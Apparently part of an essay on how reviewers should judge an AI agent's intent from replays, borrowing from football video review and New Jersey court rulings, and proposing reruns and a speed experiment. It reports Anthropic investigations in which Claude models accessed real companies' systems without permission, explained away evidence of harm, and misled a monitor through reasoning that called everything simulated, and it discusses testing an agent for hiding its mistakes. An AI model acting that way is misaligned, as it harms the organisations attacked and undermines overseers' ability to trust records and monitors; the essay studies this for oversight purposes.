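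Speed can affect a modern model in a simpler way if the model receives only a sample of the frames, such as one for every second of video. In the real-time replay of the deletion, the warning is on screen for 0.4 seconds, so there is a 40% chance that the model receives a frame showing it. At 8 times normal speed, the chance falls to 5%. In the slideshow, the model receives about three frames showing the warning. It might then report that the agent ignored a clear warning when reviewing the slideshow, but not mention a warning when reviewing a faster replay. This could happen even if the model has no human-like sense of time.

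## What should a reviewer do before calling an agent's action deliberate?

Football officials and courts have handled slowed footage for years, and reviewers of agents can borrow from them. The most specific rule is in the *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* of the International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes football's laws. It says officials should generally use slow motion only for facts, such as where one player touched another or whether the ball went out of play, and normal speed to judge the intensity of a challenge or whether a handball was an offence. Mather and Breivik quoted the same wording from the 2019/20 laws, and the video changes in IFAB's *Law changes 2026/27* concern which decisions officials may review, not playback speed.

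In practice, the rule covers some judgments of intent, although it doesn't mention intent. Under the 2019/20 laws, for example, a player who deliberately touched the ball with a hand committed an offence, so officials judging a handball often had to decide whether the touch was deliberate. The rule also fits most of the evidence. Slow motion helped referees spot fouls at corner kicks, but it led elite referees to give harsher cards.

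Two other parts of the protocol are useful for reviewing agents. The referee must decide before any review, as if there were no video, and may change the decision only for a "clear and obvious error". The protocol also treats facts and judgments differently. A referee can usually accept a colleague's word on where a player was standing, but should normally go to the pitch-side monitor to judge how intense a foul was. Similarly, a reviewer could accept a colleague's report of which button an agent clicked, but should examine the evidence personally before deciding why the agent clicked it.

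A weakness of the protocol, though, is that the video assistant chooses the angle and speed the referee sees first, usually after concluding that the referee was probably wrong. The referee can ask for other views only after seeing the first.

### What New Jersey's courts decided

Courts leave more to the judge's discretion. In the New Jersey robbery case of the Knight brothers, jurors watched parts of a short surveillance video fifteen more times during their deliberations, mostly in slow motion. Sabatino (2023), in *State of New Jersey v. Fuquan K. Knight*, listed five things for judges to consider before allowing such replays, including whether the footage is hard to follow at normal speed, whether it could help identify someone, and whether it bears on a dispute about intent.

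The New Jersey Supreme Court endorsed that list in *State v. Fuquan K. Knight* in December 2024. It also held that slowing the video had not distorted it, and compared slow motion to a magnifying glass that jurors in an earlier case had used to examine a photograph of shoes. Caruso, Burns and Converse had joined other researchers in submitting a brief, but the court said the concerns raised by their experiments would first have to pass the state's test for scientific evidence.

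The magnifying glass comparison works for the main question in the Knight case, which was the identity of the men walking past a deli window. It works less well for intent, because people who watch an action in slow motion tend to think it took longer than it did, whereas a juror who looks at a shoe through a magnifying glass doesn't think the shoe is bigger.

In August 2025, New Jersey's courts responded to the case by creating a standard jury instruction on replaying video (New Jersey Courts, *Updates to Model Criminal Jury Charges*, 2025).

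### Clips that arrive already flagged

A referee who walks to the monitor knows that a colleague suspects a mistake. Walker, Staniforth and colleagues (2026), in *Psychology at the screen*, counted 250 monitor reviews in 1,520 Premier League matches over four seasons. Referees changed their decision in 233 of these reviews and kept it in 12. In the other five, they had not seen the incident before, so they had no decision to change. Excluding those five, referees changed their decision in 95% of reviews.

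Video officials filter incidents before referees review them at the monitor. Walker and colleagues cite an earlier count from 13 countries in which video officials checked 9,732 incidents and only 795 of those checks led to a review at the monitor. If the officials send only obvious mistakes, a referee with excellent independent judgment would change nearly every decision, so a high rate of changed decisions doesn't show that referees simply do what the video assistant suggests.

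Referees could reach the same 95% whether they judge the clips well or badly. If they judge every clip correctly, then 95 of every 100 clips showed a real mistake, and the referees rejected the other five suggestions. But if only 80 of every 100 clips showed a real mistake, referees who accepted all 80 of those suggestions and 15 of the 20 wrong ones would also change 95 decisions.

Walker and colleagues did not measure whether the final decisions were right, so we can't use their figures to distinguish between these possibilities. They also worked from match reports, which did not record replay speed or angle, so their result is not evidence for or against an effect of slow motion.

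A person who reviews agents is often in the referee's position, because a monitoring program has picked out the run and may have labelled it "sabotage" or "data destruction". If the reviewer agrees with the label 95% of the time, the company learns little about whether the review adds anything. The company could measure the label's effect by showing the same runs to two groups of reviewers and giving the label to only one group. It could also mix in ordinary runs that the monitor had passed, to see how often reviewers find a motive that wasn't there.

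Until someone runs such a test, it seems sensible to tell reviewers which part of a run to examine but withhold the monitor's explanation until they have written their own. This copies football's requirement that the referee decide first.

### An order of work

The reviewer should first establish what happened. For the agent that deleted a folder of customer records while freeing up space on a shared drive, this means finding out which line the click landed on, whether the list of files had just refreshed, and whether a warning appeared and what its text was. The reviewer can answer these questions at any playback speed, though single frames may be best. The answers should describe actions without implying a motive, so "clicked Delete with the folder selected" is better than "got rid of the records".

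The reviewer should then take the times from the log. Even in ordinary surveillance footage, the on-screen clock may not show the actual time (Sabatino, 2025), and an agent's replay may also omit the waits between steps or show every step for three seconds. The log should show the wall-clock time at which the software captured each screen, sent it to the model, received the output and carried out the click. For the deletion, these times show whether the model had received the warning before the software clicked "Confirm". They are less useful for correcting the reviewer's impression of how much time the agent had, because knowing the real duration only partly removed the effect of slow motion in people.

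Next, the reviewer should look at the instruction, the screen content sent to the model, and the resulting action side by side. The instruction includes any text the agent could have taken as one, such as an email it opened or text on a web page. If the replay software shows these in separate views, someone should put them on one page for the few steps that matter, so that the reviewer doesn't focus on the action and overlook what prompted it.

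Only then should the reviewer record a judgment of intent. It needs its own entry, apart from the description of the harm, so that blame for the loss doesn't colour it. The entry should also specify how the reviewer watched the run. For example:

*Selected and deleted the folder on purpose, probably as a literal reading of the instruction. No evidence yet of any other aim. Moderately confident. Watched the slideshow once and the real-time video twice. Had not read the monitor's explanation.*

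A second reviewer can then check the judgment using a different version of the replay. If the two reviewers disagree, the presentation might be the reason.

The next table shows how much support each measure has. All of the evidence comes from footage of people, so applying it to agents is a further inference.

| Measure | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use slow motion for facts only | Tested on people | Referees spotted more fouls at corner kicks in slow motion, but elite referees also gave harsher cards |
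| Watch at normal speed as well | Partly effective | Seeing both speeds removed well over half of the effect on murder verdicts |
| Check the real times | Partly effective | A clock reduced the effect of slow motion, while a speed label made no detectable difference to it |
| Give the instruction and the action equal prominence | Tested on people, with mixed results | Equal-focus recordings reduced the bias in most interrogation experiments, but two large Japanese experiments found no bias to reduce |
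| Warn reviewers which way they are likely to err | Partly effective | A specific warning about camera angle helped with false confessions in one experiment |
| Judge before reading the monitor's explanation | Only inferred | Football requires a first decision, but Walker and colleagues had no comparison without one |
| Record intent separately from harm, with the presentation used | Only inferred | People's judgments of blame can influence their judgments of intent |

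### Running the agent again

A replay shows only what the agent did once. To know why the agent deleted the folder, it would help to know what it would have done if the instruction had been different. Nobody could put John Lewis back in the doorway of the shop to see whether he would fire again, but investigators can often do something close to that with an agent. They restore the files, the screen and the text that the model had received just before the action, change one thing, and let the agent continue.

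They have to do this many times because a model's output usually involves some chance, so the same starting point can lead to different actions. As an invented example, suppose investigators rerun the deletion 40 times in each of four versions.

| What the investigators changed | Runs in which the agent deleted the customer records |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 of 40 |
| They stopped the list of files from refreshing before the click | 29 of 40 |
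| They removed the instruction to delete everything unopened for a year | 4 of 40 |
| They removed all trace of the agent's earlier mistake | 31 of 40 |

The agent deleted the folder in 75% of the unchanged runs, so the original deletion was not a fluke. Freezing the list made almost no difference, which suggests the cause wasn't a misplaced click. Without the instruction, the deletion rate fell to 10%, a drop of 65 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of about 16 points. The agent was probably taking a careless instruction literally, and the remedy is a better instruction.

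The last row is weaker evidence against concealment than it looks. If the agent had wanted to hide its mistake, deletions should have become less common when the investigators removed all trace of the mistake. They became slightly more common, but the margin of error on that difference is about 19 points, so the true effect could still be a fall of up to 16 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take 500 to 600 runs of each version.

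If deletions had stayed near 30 without the instruction but fallen to 5 without the mistake, the counts would have pointed to concealment. The investigators could then have moved the evidence of the mistake to another folder to see whether the agent deleted that folder instead. They could also have blocked the "Delete" button to see whether the agent tried to overwrite the files. Heider took this kind of persistence as a mark of intentional action. Reaching the same result by whatever route is open is much stronger evidence of an aim than any single click.

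Reruns can show that an action depends on something without settling whether the agent was aware of what it was doing. Knowing what the action depends on is often enough to choose a remedy. To find out, for example, whether the agent knew that the records were valuable, the investigators would have to vary the evidence of their value and see whether the agent's behavior changed.

The method also has practical limits. The investigators need a saved copy of everything the agent could see, because a live website may have changed since. An edit can make the record inconsistent, for instance when a later message refers to a mistake that no longer appears. If the investigators restart the agent shortly before the deletion, its earlier actions remain in the model's input and may make it more likely to continue.

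### How Anthropic looked for recklessness and concealment

Anthropic published an investigation of this kind, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in September 2026. It examined four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

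In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated in their written reasoning. It took this as a sign that they had attacked real targets by mistake. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September because it thought it had been wrong to make such strong claims about what the models believed based only on their own statements.

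The investigators concluded that the models had been reckless, meaning willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task. They also found biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its targets were real. They found no attempt to hide evidence of the actions and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, and some of the models had tried to stop the task. Recklessness and concealment call for different remedies. A reckless agent needs training and limits that make it stop when it might do harm, but an agent that hides its actions would also undermine the records reviewers depend on.

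Reruns provided some of the best evidence of recklessness. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company. When investigators restarted it from parts of the record, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real left that rate about the same (67%). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and a direct note forbidding access cut it to zero. So the model's actions depended on whether it had permission, but in its reasoning it questioned whether it was authorised in only 1.5% of reruns.

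Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most, responded differently. At one point in its run, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which its reasoning acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from taking the original route. This is closer to recklessness in criminal law, because acknowledging the risk did not make the model less likely to go ahead.

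A reviewer who watched a single replay of a third model could reasonably have formed the opposite impression and credited it with restraint. That model, an internal one used for research, attacked several systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. But when investigators restarted it from that moment and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. When they replaced the company's name with an invented one, it never backed off. The evidence that the company was real did affect the model's behaviour, but the original run had turned out unusually well.

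A reviewer who views the instruction beside the action should also note how much text came between them. Placing an old instruction next to a new action can make the agent look more defiant than it was. In the reruns, Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90% of the time when the last thing it had received was the investigators' reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped immediately 40% of the time.

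Written reasoning was useful but incomplete, and sometimes misleading. When Anthropic tested one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the actions, their results and the user's messages, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning helped in the research model's case, because the monitor would probably have missed that incident if the model had not written about the harm it was causing. A reviewer could therefore judge the actions once without the reasoning and once with it, and examine any difference.

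Questioning an agent afterwards has similar problems. When asked whether it was authorised to enter the company's system, Opus 4.7 said yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. The concession was correct, but the follow-up questions were leading, so it doesn't show that the model knew it lacked permission when it acted.

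Anthropic's conclusion about concealment is firmer for the models' actions than for their statements. Investigators can search a record for deleted evidence or false reports, but it is much harder to establish whether a model's reasoning honestly reflected how it reached its decisions. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when it was promised that its answer would stay private, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for reading the model's internal activity also found hints of doubt that were missing from its reasoning. Anthropic considers those hints weak evidence, partly because the tools can produce false explanations.

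Anthropic also has an interest in finding that its models were reckless rather than deceptive. It has agreed to let METR, an outside organisation, investigate the incidents with access to its records and staff.

### An experiment on replay speed

Researchers could test whether playback speed affects people who review agents by adapting the design that Mather and Breivik used with football officials. Each official saw every incident once, and Mather and Breivik rotated the speeds so that every incident appeared equally often at each speed. This design lets researchers compare each person's judgments across speeds without the person recognising a clip they have already judged.

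For agents, the researchers could prepare 24 runs that each end in a harmful deletion. In eight, the list refreshes just before the click and the agent deletes the wrong folder. In another eight, it follows a careless instruction literally. In the last eight, it follows an instruction, hidden from the replay, to remove evidence of a mistake. This instruction stands in for an unwanted aim. Reruns would confirm that each deletion depends on the cause the researchers intended, so this experiment would have right answers, unlike most experiments with footage of people.

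Each reviewer would watch twelve runs at normal speed and twelve at quarter speed, with four of each kind at each speed. The normal-speed clips would play four times so that viewing time was equal. Reviewers would rate from 0 to 10 how deliberate the deletion of those particular records was, and choose the most likely cause.

The number of reviewers depends mainly on the size of the effect. For basketball fouls at quarter speed, the effect on perceived intent was *d* = 0.28. In a paired design like this one, *d* is the average difference between a person's ratings at the two speeds, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The usual approximation for the number of people is:

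*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ *d*)² = (2.80 ÷ 0.28)² = 100

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. An exact calculation adds about two people.

The formula assumes that the differences are roughly normally distributed and that slowing a pointer affects reviewers as much as slowing a foul affects viewers of basketball. The second assumption could easily be wrong. If the effect were only 0.15, as results from the later participants in the basketball experiment suggest, the researchers would need about 350 reviewers. Averaging over twelve runs at each speed should make each person's ratings steadier. But the formula also leaves out differences between runs, so the analysis should allow the effect of speed to vary from run to run.

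If slow motion raised the ratings for misplaced clicks as much as for the secret aim, it would make reviewers more suspicious but no more accurate. If it raised them only for the secret aim, it would help reviewers tell the cases apart, and a rule against slow motion would do harm.

The researchers could also test whether checking times in the log protects reviewers from the effect of playback speed. They would give the log to half of the reviewers and compare the effect in the two groups. This takes far more people because it means comparing one difference with another. They would need about 200 reviewers in each group if the log removed the whole effect of 0.28, and about 800 in each if it removed half.
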